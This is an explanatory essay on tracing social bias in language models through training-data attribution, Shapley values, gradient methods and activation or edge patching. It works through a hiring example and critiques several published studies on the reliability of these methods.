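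Comparing stages of training can help locate the source of a bias. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) covered 29 models and 177 occupations in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. Alignment is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If it amplifies the role of race, as they claim in their title, pretraining can't be the whole explanation. That is compatible with An and Rudinger's result, because pretraining could supply the associations and alignment could change how much they affect the model's choices.

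Training-data attribution aims to go further and credit individual documents, by estimating what retraining without each one would do. The standard estimate, called an influence function, is

change in log-odds from removing document z ≈ (1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training documents and f is the log-odds to be explained. ∇f describes how f responds to small changes in the weights, and ∇L(z) describes how the model's error on document z responds to them. H describes how sharply the total error curves around the trained weights. For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion rows and columns, so the calculation needs further approximations.

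Tracing a model's output to individual training documents works best when a few documents matter a lot, as when a model repeats an unusual fact. A group preference probably comes from many documents that each have a small effect. If a million documents contributed equally to an advantage of 0.41, each would account for about 0.0000004, and the top hundred would account for almost none of it. The model also learns the same thing from many documents, so removing any one of them may change nothing even if together they cause the whole preference.

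It makes more sense to add up the estimates for each kind of document, such as crime reports or company web pages, and average them over many names and prompts. The result would be a hypothesis about which kinds contribute to the bias. Researchers could test it by retraining a smaller model without those documents. Outsiders can seldom begin this work, because most developers of leading models don't publish their training data.

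The names Christopher Taylor and Andrew Harris would be a good test of training-data attribution, because far fewer documents mention either name than mention race. Attribution would reveal little about the Tufa and the Weki, because the model learned to prefer one of them for a job during the game itself. At most, the training data could explain why the model generalises so quickly from a few results.

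## What can scoring each word of the prompt reveal, and where does it fail?

Anyone who writes a prompt can see all of it, whereas few outsiders can see a model's training data. Input attribution divides the credit for an answer among the pieces of the prompt. In the accountancy example, it would give a number to "Claire", "Jefferson", "licence" and every other word, and a large number on a name might reveal a bias. But several reasonable methods of calculating these numbers exist, they often give different results, and most don't measure what would happen if the name changed.

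### Three questions, three answers

Suppose a prompt has only two pieces, a name and an instruction to answer with one letter. A researcher blanks out one or both, and measures how far the log-odds of "A" move from their value when both are blank:

| Pieces present | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Name only | 0 |
| Instruction only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1.0 |

Removing the name from the full prompt lowers the log-odds by 0.8, while adding it to the blank prompt changes nothing. Both figures are correct, but neither method divides the total of 1.0 between the name and the instruction. The removal effects (0.8 for the name and 1.0 for the instruction) add up to 1.8, while the effects of adding each piece alone add up to 0.2. Neither sum matches the total because 0.8 of it appears only when both pieces are present.

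The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a jointly earned sum among players, is a compromise. It adds the pieces one at a time, records how much each changes the total when it arrives, and averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of pieces, v(S) is the change in log-odds when only the pieces in S are present, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out piece i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S come before i. With two pieces, the fraction is always one half, so the name gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 and the instruction gets ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 1.0 = 0.6.

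So the name's contribution is 0, 0.4 or 0.8, depending on the question. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties: the values add up to the total, pieces that always contribute equally get equal values, a piece that never changes anything gets zero, and when two games are added together, each piece's value is the sum of its values in the separate games. In this sense 0.4 is the only fair share for the name, but that doesn't mean any particular change to the prompt would have an effect of 0.4.

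### Following the slope

Exact Shapley values require up to 2ⁿ prompts. Gradient methods are much cheaper, but they need access to the model's weights. The gradient is the rate at which the log-odds change when the numbers in a token's vector change very slightly. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, averages this rate along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

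In the two-piece example, let the name's value n and the instruction's value i each range from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). One formula for the log-odds that reproduces all four rows of the table is 0.2i + 0.8ni. Its gradient for the name is 0.8i, which is 0 at the blank prompt and 0.8 at the full one. The average gradient along the line between those prompts is 0.4, the same as the name's Shapley value.

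But the formula 0.2i + 0.8n²i also reproduces all four rows, and with it integrated gradients assigns 0.53 to the name and 0.47 to the instruction. Two models can therefore give the same outputs on all four prompts and still get different scores, because the method also depends on intermediate inputs, such as n = 0.5, that no real prompt can produce.

### A choice between two flights

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024), a working paper revised in November 2026, makes the most thorough use of Shapley values on a forced choice. It tests four open models: Meta's Muse Glimmer, Qwen 3.8 27B, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. In the main example, the model must answer "A" or "B" to choose between Flight A, which takes five hours and costs $200, and Flight B, which takes two hours and costs $350.

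Changes to the prompt that no passenger would care about shifted the models' answers. Four invisible characters after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Five blank lines lowered the same probability for the smaller Gemma model from 0.915 to 0.593.

To divide the credit, Mohammadi split the prompt into 49 pieces (words, values and line breaks) and replaced each missing word with an underscore. The Shapley values are estimates from 1,000 random orderings of these pieces, which takes about 50,000 prompts for one question. The "attribute share" is the share of total credit, ignoring sign, that goes to the two prices and two travel times. Over 16 versions of the flight question, the median share was 8.6 per cent for Muse Glimmer, 19.1 for Qwen, 26.3 for the smaller Gemma model and 37.7 for the larger one.

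The models do use the prices and times, despite these shares. All four models chose the better flight, with a probability above 0.9, whenever one flight was better in some respect and worse in none. Four pieces out of 49 would get only 8.2 per cent of the credit if every piece counted equally. Most of the credit goes to other pieces because the total includes everything that separates a complete question from a page of underscores.

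In the example above, the piece with the largest Shapley value for Muse Glimmer was the letter "B" at the end of the instruction "Answer with a single letter, A or B." The other two measures give a different picture (positive numbers favour "A"):

| Piece | Added alone | Shapley value | Effect in the full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200", Flight A | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| "$350", Flight B | −0.25 | −0.03 | 1.50 |
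| "2 hours", Flight B | 0.06 | −0.37 | −2.31 |
| "or", in the instruction | −0.12 | −0.72 | −3.06 |
| Final "B", in the instruction | −4.94 | −1.30 | −2.00 |

The final "B" ranks first mainly because it has a very large effect when everything else is blank. In the prompt as written, the two-hour travel time matters more. The $350 price has a Shapley value close to zero, although removing it from the full prompt changes the log-odds by 1.5.

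A second set of tests avoids the underscores. Mohammadi wrote ten small edits to the flight question, such as "Option" for "Flight" or a semicolon for a comma, and compared them with a $150 change in Flight A's price. For Muse Glimmer and Qwen, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change in half of the 16 versions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit in three-quarters of the versions. The edits also changed the effect of the price. Raising the price lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 3.25 under the original wording and 2.50 after all ten edits.

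The ten edits can be combined to give 1,024 wordings of one question. Mohammadi inserted "only" before "$200" in each, a classic way to make a price seem small. For Muse Glimmer, the word raised the cheaper flight's probability in 347 wordings, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. The original wording was one of the 347, so a researcher who tested only that wording would have reported that the cue works. For the Gemma models, "only" had a more consistent effect, though the opposite of the intended one. It made the cheaper flight less likely in nearly every wording.

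### From flights to applicants

These are choices between products, and no prompt mentions anyone's race or gender, so the results are not evidence of a group preference and the shares can't be applied to hiring. A low share for the flights' attributes is a warning sign because a traveller should care about the price. An employer should ignore an applicant's name, so a low share for the name would be good news if the share could be trusted.

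Another of Mohammadi's tests suggests that words can greatly change a model's choice while receiving little of the credit. Adding the sentence "You are a consumer" lowered the smaller Gemma model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, yet the sentence received only about 1 per cent of the credit. Mohammadi concludes that such a description changes how the model responds to the flights. A name could work the same way. If "Latoya" made a model give less weight to six years' experience, much of the effect could show up as credit for the words about experience.

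The sensitivity to wording probably does carry over, since rewording also changed the answers in the earlier tests on human lives.

The edit test's design carries over best because each of its prompts is a complete question. In the accountancy prompt, the log-odds of "A" rise from 1.39 with Jefferson first to 2.20 with Olson first, a difference of 0.81 (twice the group preference of 0.41). A researcher could divide this difference between first names and surnames with two more prompts that compare Claire Jefferson and Latoya Olson, one in each order. Suppose the log-odds are 1.89 with Claire Jefferson first and 1.49 with Latoya Olson first. Swapping the first names then adds 0.50 if the surnames have not yet been swapped and 0.71 if they have. Swapping the surnames adds 0.10 before the first names are swapped and 0.31 after. The Shapley values are about 0.6 for first names and 0.2 for surnames.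 The effects of place and letter cancel out because Candidate A comes first in all four prompts.

### The choices behind a score

Most attribution studies use blanks or some other neutral baseline instead of a second real name, and the baseline determines what the scores mean. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a new baseline for integrated gradients, cites earlier arguments that different baselines reflect different ideas of what counts as missing. Suppose a model favours any named candidate over an unnamed one. "Olson" and "Jefferson" would both get large scores when measured against a blank, even though the model has no group preference.

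Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different ways of calculating Shapley values give very different results, which undermines the claim that the Shapley value is the unique answer. Some versions credit features the model never uses. This can happen when the method replaces a removed feature with values that are typical given the remaining features. For example, if a model reads only surnames, the first name "Latoya" can still receive credit because it makes certain surnames more likely.

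In Mohammadi's tests, the choice of baseline mattered less than how the words were grouped. For Qwen, the median attribute share stayed between 16.4 and 24.6 per cent after replacing the underscores with nothing or with random tokens, or measuring probabilities instead of log-odds. Grouping the words into ten phrases raised it from 19.1 to 40.8 per cent, and combining everything except the four values into one piece raised it to 64.7 per cent. Grouping is a particular problem for names because, when each token is scored separately, a three-token name's credit is spread over three scores. Comparing the highest-scoring token in each name could therefore make the rarer name look less important.

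Averaging over orders also means averaging over many garbled prompts. When a given piece is added, about half of the other 48 are missing on average. Nobody would send a hiring system a line such as "Candidate _ is _ Olson", and the model's response to it may have little to do with how it treats real applicants.

Even with sensible partial prompts, a Shapley value is an average that can hide opposing effects. Putting both flights on one line raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 0.38 when it was the first edit and lowered them by 0.38 when it was the last. The edit's Shapley value was −0.08. A piece that never matters could get a similar score, so Mohammadi also reports each piece's effect alone and in the full prompt.

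Random sampling causes a further problem when a service supplies answers but not probabilities. The Shapley values add up because each partial prompt appears in the calculation once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that if the model answers the same partial prompt differently the second time, the two terms no longer cancel. Storing and reusing the first answer restores the sum, but the method then divides up the result of one random draw. Averaging many answers to each partial prompt would reduce the noise but require many more calls to the model.

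Some tools also depart from Shapley's formula. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) scores each partial prompt by how closely the words of the model's response match its response to the full prompt. A token's score is the average similarity with the token minus the average without it. These averages don't use the weights in Shapley's formula, so the results are not generally Shapley values. With one-letter answers, the measure would also miss any change in log-odds too small to change the letter.

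### What no such score can guarantee

Better software would fix some of these problems, but not all. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit that covers a whole class of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, the standard family of tools based on Shapley values. Methods in this class have two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
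- **Linear:** if the model only adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends on its own function alone.

The theorem assumes that features can vary continuously and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes that the model could be any of a rich set of functions, including those built from a few straight pieces, which neural networks can easily represent. Suppose someone wants to know which of two ways a model responds to changes in a feature, and has only the scores to go on. Then, for any test they use,

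specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of ruling it out when it is absent. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which meets this limit exactly, so no test based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

For example, suppose a model rates applicants by years of experience alone, and its output rises by 1 between zero years (the baseline) and six. By completeness, six years of experience gets a score of 1. After six years, the output might keep rising, or it might fall because the model treats the applicant as overqualified. The score is 1 in both cases, so an applicant can't learn from it whether a seventh year would help. The general proof similarly keeps the model's behavior near the real input fixed and changes the function elsewhere to give the feature any desired score.

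Every complete and linear method gives this bent function the same score. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses two such methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, and treats agreement between them as grounds for more confidence. Agreement can rule out errors peculiar to one method, but not this failure, which both share.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the scores might work better on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and similar local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no better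 than guessing on images.

Their remedy is to change the feature and run the model again, many times if necessary. For ten features that vary together, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small but real effect more than 90 per cent of the time, assuming the output never changes too steeply. Swapping one applicant's name for another needs far fewer runs, because the researcher already knows which change to test.

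In a later paper, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones, and that gradients are informative only for functions whose slopes and curvature stay small. Their results also apply to counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input that would have changed the decision. All of these results cover tables of data, not text. So if swapping names changes one answer, the names mattered in that prompt, but drawing conclusions about other prompts requires testing more of them or assuming that the model behaves simply.

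*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a more positive result. A researcher can safely drop a feature if its SHAP values are close to zero throughout the data after each feature has been shuffled independently, so that the calculation covers every combination of values. People often drop features without this shuffling, which is unsafe because a model can depend on a feature whose SHAP values are all exactly zero. In a hiring template, shuffling means pairing every name with every résumé, job and place in the list. If the names' scores are still close to zero, the names hardly matter within that template. Good audits already mix names and résumés in this way for other reasons.

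Bilodeau and colleagues say the theorem's proof extends beyond continuous features to those with more than a few possible values, which would include names in a prompt. A name's score against a blank therefore doesn't guarantee anything about what a different name would do. Comparing two names directly avoids this problem because one name is the baseline for the other. By completeness, the scores must then add up to the effect of swapping the names.

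### Scores in studies of social bias

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested how well attribution detects bias. Their models judged whether online comments that mentioned a race, gender or religion were hateful. For each comment, they measured how much the model's probability changed when they swapped the group words, for example "black" for "white". They then checked whether 16 variants of attribution methods gave those words higher scores in the comments where the swap changed the probability more.

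The best methods gave the group words higher scores in predictions that changed more when those words were swapped. In one test on race with the model Qwen3-4B, the researchers ranked 4,000 predictions by the size of the gradient on the group words. Swapping the words changed the probability by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the top half, compared with 0.1 in the bottom half. Deleting the words and measuring the change also worked well.

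Two things qualify this success. First, with gradients and similar methods, versions that keep only the size of a score did considerably better than versions that also keep its direction. Size alone can't show which way a group word pushed the answer. Deleting the words avoids this problem, because the resulting change has a direction. Second, when a model is almost certain of its answer, changing the prompt hardly affects the answer's probability, and the gradient of that probability is small too. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect the model's confidence rather than its reliance on the group words. Repeating the comparison in log-odds would help separate the two.

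The scores were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. No scoring method consistently did as well as simply swapping the group words in a few hundred comments and averaging the changes. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how attribution behaves, which makes scores from different models hard to compare. They left out models that reason before answering because most of the credit went to the reasoning rather than the comment.

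*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a similar weakness, in that the raw size of attribution scores failed to identify the decisions that bias had changed. Its method still uses such scores to explain a decision, but flags the decision by altering the protected features and checking the result.

Some attribution methods have position biases of their own. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two small models on random strings of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn and no reason for one token to score higher than another. Yet on strings of full stops and commas, the plain gradient usually gave the highest score to a token near the start in one of the models. With integrated gradients, the highest-scoring tokens were spread more evenly over the positions but were more often full stops than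 commas. Quirks of the trained models may explain some of this, but different methods gave different patterns for the same model, so the methods must cause at least part of it. Anyone who scores the accountancy prompt should therefore do so with the names in both orders, since a high score for "Olson" might only mean that her name comes first.

Attribution has a clearer advantage when nobody knows which words to swap. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) removes explicit signs of gender from letters and trains models to guess the applicant's gender from what remains. SHAP then picks out the words that contribute most to the guesses. These words suggest what to test in a hiring model, though they can't show that the model uses them against anyone. Replacing each word with a neutral one and rerunning the hiring model would show which words affect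 its choices.

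## Can the bias be located in particular parts of the network?

Swapping the two accountants' names shows that the names affect the answer, but not which parts of the network carry the effect. To find those parts, researchers keep the prompt the same and change the network's activations while it runs. Several teams report that a social bias is located in a small share of a network's connections, or in a few layers. Some parts clearly matter more than others, but it is much less certain that those parts are the mechanism of the bias, or that another team would find the same ones.

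### Activation patching

Activation patching takes three runs of the model, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*:

1. **Clean run:** the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher stores its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** the model processes a prompt that lacks the feature of interest, and the researcher stores those activations too.
3. **Patched run:** the model processes the original prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its value from the corrupted run. All later layers then compute with the replacement.

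In the accountancy example, the clean prompt has Olson as Candidate A, and the log-odds of "A" are 2.20. The corrupted prompt exchanges the names, and the log-odds are 1.39. Suppose the researcher patches the output of one attention head at the last token, and the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 2.00. That head accounts for 0.20 of the total difference of 0.81, or about a quarter. In general,

effect of part e = L(clean prompt, with e from the corrupted run) − L(clean prompt)

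where L is the quantity to explain, here the log-odds of "A".

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by putting the head's clean activation into the corrupted run. If the log-odds then rise only from 1.39 to 1.44, the head can do little to restore the preference by itself. This tests whether a part is sufficient for the preference, whereas patching the clean run tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ because one part's effect may depend on the other parts. Later heads also sometimes compensate when researchers disable an important one, which makes the disabled head look less important than it was.

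The corrupted prompt determines what the method can find, as the baseline does in input attribution. Swapping the names finds the parts of the network that respond to any difference between them, while replacing both with "abc" finds the parts that respond to the presence of a name.

The technique comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that doesn't. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, credit Jesse Vig and colleagues with pioneering its use on bias in 2020. Vig's team traced gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to a small subset of its attention heads and neurons. (A neuron is a single number computed inside a feed-forward block.)

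### A cheaper estimate

Many later studies patch edges, which are the connections that carry the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one. Patching an edge changes what the first component sends to the second, but not what it sends elsewhere. A circuit is a subset of components and edges that is said to produce a particular behaviour.

Patching every edge is rarely practical. Llama 3 8B has 542,257 edges by one count, so testing each of them on 660 prompts would take about 358 million patched runs. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation per prompt, or fewer than 2,000 passes in total:

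estimated effect of an edge = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · ∂L/∂(input)

The term in brackets is the change in the sending component's output, and the gradient is taken with respect to the receiving component's input. Multiplying them assumes that L changes at a constant rate throughout the change. Suppose L contains the term 0.1a², and patching lowers a from 3 to 1. The true effect is a fall of 0.8, but the gradient at a = 3 is 0.6, so the estimate is a fall of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

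Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compared such estimates with exact patching in GPT-2 Small. Even the exact effect of an edge varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. The standard deviation of the estimates was often larger than their mean.

### The "us vs. them" study

In October 2026, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues applied edge attribution patching to a group bias in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*. They tested GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, none of which is recent. Their 660 prompts combine 165 identities with four sentence patterns, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so ___". The bias score is the total probability of positive words among the most likely next tokens, minus the total probability of negative words among them. The words come from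 a list of about 10,000 that people had rated for happiness.

In all four models, 30-token continuations about "us" were more positive than those about "them". But the next-token scores were higher for prompts about "them" than for prompts about "us" in every model (0.267 against 0.233 in Llama 3). This is the opposite of the expected bias if the score measures what its definition says. Prama and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

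Another difficulty is the choice of corrupted prompt, which in the main experiments replaces the identity with "abc" and leaves "we" unchanged. Patching then finds the edges through which a word like "liberals" affects how positive the next word is. Changing "we" to "they" would target the contrast between the groups more directly. The researchers also tried this, but chose "abc" because the resulting circuits usually reproduced the score slightly better.

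They then patched the highest-ranked 1 per cent of edges and compared the results with those from patching the same number of random edges. The table gives the percentage fall in the bias score and in accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation:

| Model | Bias score, ranked edges | Bias score, random edges | HellaSwag, ranked edges | HellaSwag, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
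| GPT-2 Small | 3.2 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8 | 5.7 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.4 | 6.3 | 64.2 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.6 | 9.9 | 54.0 | 50.4 |

The ranked edges affected the bias score two to four times as much as random ones, which is good evidence that the ranking found something relevant. But patching also did severe damage. It raised Llama 3's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 101,000 for the ranked edges and about 303,000 for random ones. A model that treated all of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens as equally likely would have a perplexity of 128,256.

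Such damage can lower the bias score without making the model more even-handed. If positive words have a probability of 0.40 and negative words 0.16, the score is 0.24. Halving both probabilities halves the score, but positive words are still two and a half times as likely. Damage can't fully explain the drop, because random edges did similar damage and lowered the score much less. Even so, 35.6 per cent can't be read as the share of the bias that those edges cause.

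Corrupting random edges harmed language ability about as much as corrupting the ranked ones, so the experiment doesn't support Prama and colleagues' conclusion that the pathways behind the bias are entangled with general language ability. It mainly shows that corrupting 1 per cent of a network's edges, more than 5,000 in Llama 3, badly damages the network.

### A fall in which score?

The claim that the bias is localized rests partly on circuits of only 30 edges. Prama and colleagues corrupted all the other edges and measured how much of the full model's bias score remained. For Llama 3 and prompts about "us", the full score was 0.233, and the circuit's score differed from it by 0.150, or 64 per cent. Across the four models and both kinds of prompt, the gap ranged from 61 to 86 per cent of the full score. Most of the signal is therefore missing, although Prama and colleagues describe the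 circuits as recovering "a substantial portion" of it.

Recovering even a third of a behaviour from 30 edges out of half a million would be impressive, but the comparison lacks a baseline score for the model with every edge corrupted. That model is in effect processing "Consider yourself abc. We are so", which might also lead to positive words. If that prompt scored 0.08, the 30 edges would have recovered almost nothing.

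Patching the top 5 per cent of edges lowered the bias score, which measures the model's behaviour, by 5.7 per cent in GPT-2 Small and 35.5 per cent in Llama 3. Removing the top 5 per cent lowered the attribution score by at least 90 per cent in both models, but this larger fall doesn't show that the bias is localized, because an attribution score is only the method's estimate of how much the edges matter. If five edges out of 100 hold 90 per cent of the total score, removing them takes away 90 per cent of it, whatever the model then writes.

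### The same models, different layers

Chandna and colleagues had already used edge attribution patching on three of these models. For nationality they used 224 prompts such as "Afghan people are so ___", and for gender 320 prompts about professions. They also concluded that bias is highly localized, but in different places:

| Model | Layers in Chandna and colleagues | Layers in Prama and colleagues |
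|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2–6 | from about 4, most at 8–9 |
| GPT-2 Large | mainly 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 | from about 18, most near 25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0–11 and 30–31 | 16–23, most near 20 |

The two studies used different prompts, scores and corruptions, so their results don't contradict each other. But they are evidence against the idea that a model has a fixed set of "bias layers" that people could find once and then repair.

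A much smaller change, adding "As expected," before "Afghan people are so", also changed the circuit. The most important edges with and without the phrase overlapped very little. The phrase also changed the models' behaviour. In GPT-2 Small, the number of nationalities that got mostly positive continuations rose from 92 to 141, while in GPT-2 Large it fell from 139 to 69. Part of the change in the circuit may therefore reflect a real change in what the model was doing.

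The circuits for nationality and gender hardly overlapped, which Chandna and colleagues take as evidence that biases are modular, with separate parts of the network for each. But low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms if adding two words can change most of the edges in the circuit for a single bias.

Corrupting the top edges usually reduced the bias. The reduction was 36 per cent for nationality in GPT-2 Small, but in GPT-2 Large the bias rose by 9 per cent. The experiment included no comparison with random edges. For nationality in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large, and for gender in Llama 2, the highest-scoring edge runs from the last feed-forward block to the output. That edge probably contributes to almost every prediction, so its high score is weak evidence that it has a specific role in bias.

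### Following attention to the two candidates

*Attention Speaks Volumes* (Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran, 2025) studies prompts much closer to the accountancy one. A typical example describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a cab, then asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The text gives no basis for an answer. The paper's method, ATLAS, first measures how strongly the last token attends to the favoured person in each layer, averaged over the heads, and picks the three layers where this attention is highest. It then scales down the attention to that person in those layers to make the two people as close to equally likely as it can.

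The method usually picks layers around the last third of the network. In the main results, it reduced bias in every category in all four models. Perplexity rose by an average of only 0.34 per cent, so the method did far less damage than patching thousands of edges. Adiga and colleagues report an average of e^(1 − b), where b is the favoured person's probability divided by the other's. For questions about age, GPT-J's score rose from 0.309 to 0.746. If every prompt had the same b, that would mean b fell from about 2.2 to about 1.3. For race and ethnicity in Llama 3, b would have fallen only from about 1.6 to about 1.5.

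This is better evidence about how to weaken a preference than about where it arises. The method searches for the best scaling separately for each prompt, with an even split as the target, so some success is almost guaranteed. In a useful control on GPT-J, scaling the chosen layers worked better than scaling random, middle-ranked or bottom-ranked ones. But the chosen layers have the most attention to scale. Halving an attention weight of 0.2 removes 0.1, while halving a weight of 0.02 removes only 0.01.

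We would also expect late attention to the favoured candidate if the network had already made the choice. The heads that copy a chosen option's letter into the output, for example, attend to that option after the network has chosen it.

ATLAS would also fail to separate group from position in the accountancy prompt. Because the model favours the first candidate in both orders, the method would reduce attention to Olson in one order and to Jefferson in the other. It would mostly remove the position effect, which is much larger than the group preference.

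### Does removing the parts work elsewhere?

A more demanding test is to remove the supposed source of a bias and check whether the bias also disappears in situations that weren't used to find it. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) did this for racially associated names in *Breaking Down Bias*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of their prompts asks for advice on a purchase, and the model suggests different prices depending on whether the name is Hunter Becker or Jamal Washington. They measure bias as the difference between the groups, which is closer to a group preference than a score for how positive one group's text is.

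One study scored each neuron by its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights, and ranked the neurons separately for white and Black names. It then pruned the neurons that ranked near the top only for Black names, by setting them to zero. It did the same for attention heads, scoring each head by how much later tokens attend to the name. Pruning neurons generally worked better than pruning heads.

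The average bias fell almost to zero when the test prompts came from the same context as the prompts used to choose the neurons. It fell by only about 40 per cent when the researchers chose neurons using financial decisions and tested them on commercial transactions. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways that depend on context. They therefore argue that the law should hold companies that deploy a model for a particular use responsible for its bias in that use.

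The neurons may instead work badly in commerce because the method found a set that fits the financial prompts too closely. Many different sets might remove the bias in financial decisions, and another of them might also work in commerce. Poor transfer shows that these neurons aren't a general solution, but it doesn't rule one out.

Setting a neuron to zero also changes more than the difference between groups. If a neuron averages 2.6 for Black names and 2.4 for white names, the difference is 0.2, but pruning removes more than 2 from both. This can be misleading, as Yavuz (2026) shows in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* He chose 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the log-odds of the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Yet replacing the 12 activations with their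 values from questions about other capitals changed nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, but apparently no information about the particular question. Comparing lists for two groups, as Ma and colleagues did, should exclude most neurons like this. Replacing activations with their average over both groups would be a cleaner test.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

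A trained network can have several equally good explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to check every circuit in it, with two hidden layers of three neurons. It computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each computed this function perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations. The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five.

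Some of this abundance may be limited to tiny networks with one simple task, since the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several operations at once. Méloux and colleagues also note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Uniqueness does matter when someone claims to have found how the model does something.

Yavuz tested the same question in real language models, using riddles that take two steps. The Lion King's main character is Simba, and Simba's enemy is Scar, so a question about the enemy of the film's main character should be answered "Scar". For each riddle, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the easier question about the main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Patching 12 random neurons never had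 this effect.

Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, he could test them all. In the Lion King riddle, as few as four neurons were enough to change the preference in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference. Two teams could therefore report entirely different sets of neurons and both be right that their set changed the preference.

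Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence was low. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the log-odds of the right answer over the intermediate one were below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases above that. Yavuz chose the threshold after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming. If it holds, choices between equally qualified people would be harder to explain, because the log-odds are usually small. Both values in the accountancy example are well below 4.

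### How much circuits vary

Even with one method and one task, the circuit depends on which prompts are used to find it. In their work on statistical estimation, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from each set of prompts, for three tasks and three models, and extracted a circuit from each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either, and found an average of 0.56. The overlap was higher, at 0.80, when they rephrased the prompts, but below 0.10 for some changes of settings. They point out that unstable results don't prove that several correct circuits exist, because too few prompts or poor estimates can also cause instability.

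These figures help in judging whether "us" and "them" have separate circuits. Prama and colleagues compared the top 300 edges for each and found an overlap of 76 per cent in GPT-2 Small, 69 per cent in GPT-2 Large, 51 per cent in Llama 2 and 33 per cent in Llama 3. Random sets would share less than 1 per cent. On the measure Méloux and his co-authors use, 76 per cent becomes 0.61 and 33 per cent becomes 0.20. Extracting the circuit for a single behaviour twice from different samples might also give an overlap of about 0.61. The 0.20 for Llama 3 is low enough to suggest a real difference, although circuits also tend to be less stable in larger models.

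The models' top edges changed after further training. After training on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test prompts, GPT-2 Small kept 92 per cent of its top edges for "us", but Llama 2 kept only 2 per cent. After training meant to reduce the bias, Llama 3 kept none of its original edges for "us", but 84 per cent of those for both kinds of prompt combined. We can't tell how much of this change came from training without knowing how much the edges change when only the prompts change.

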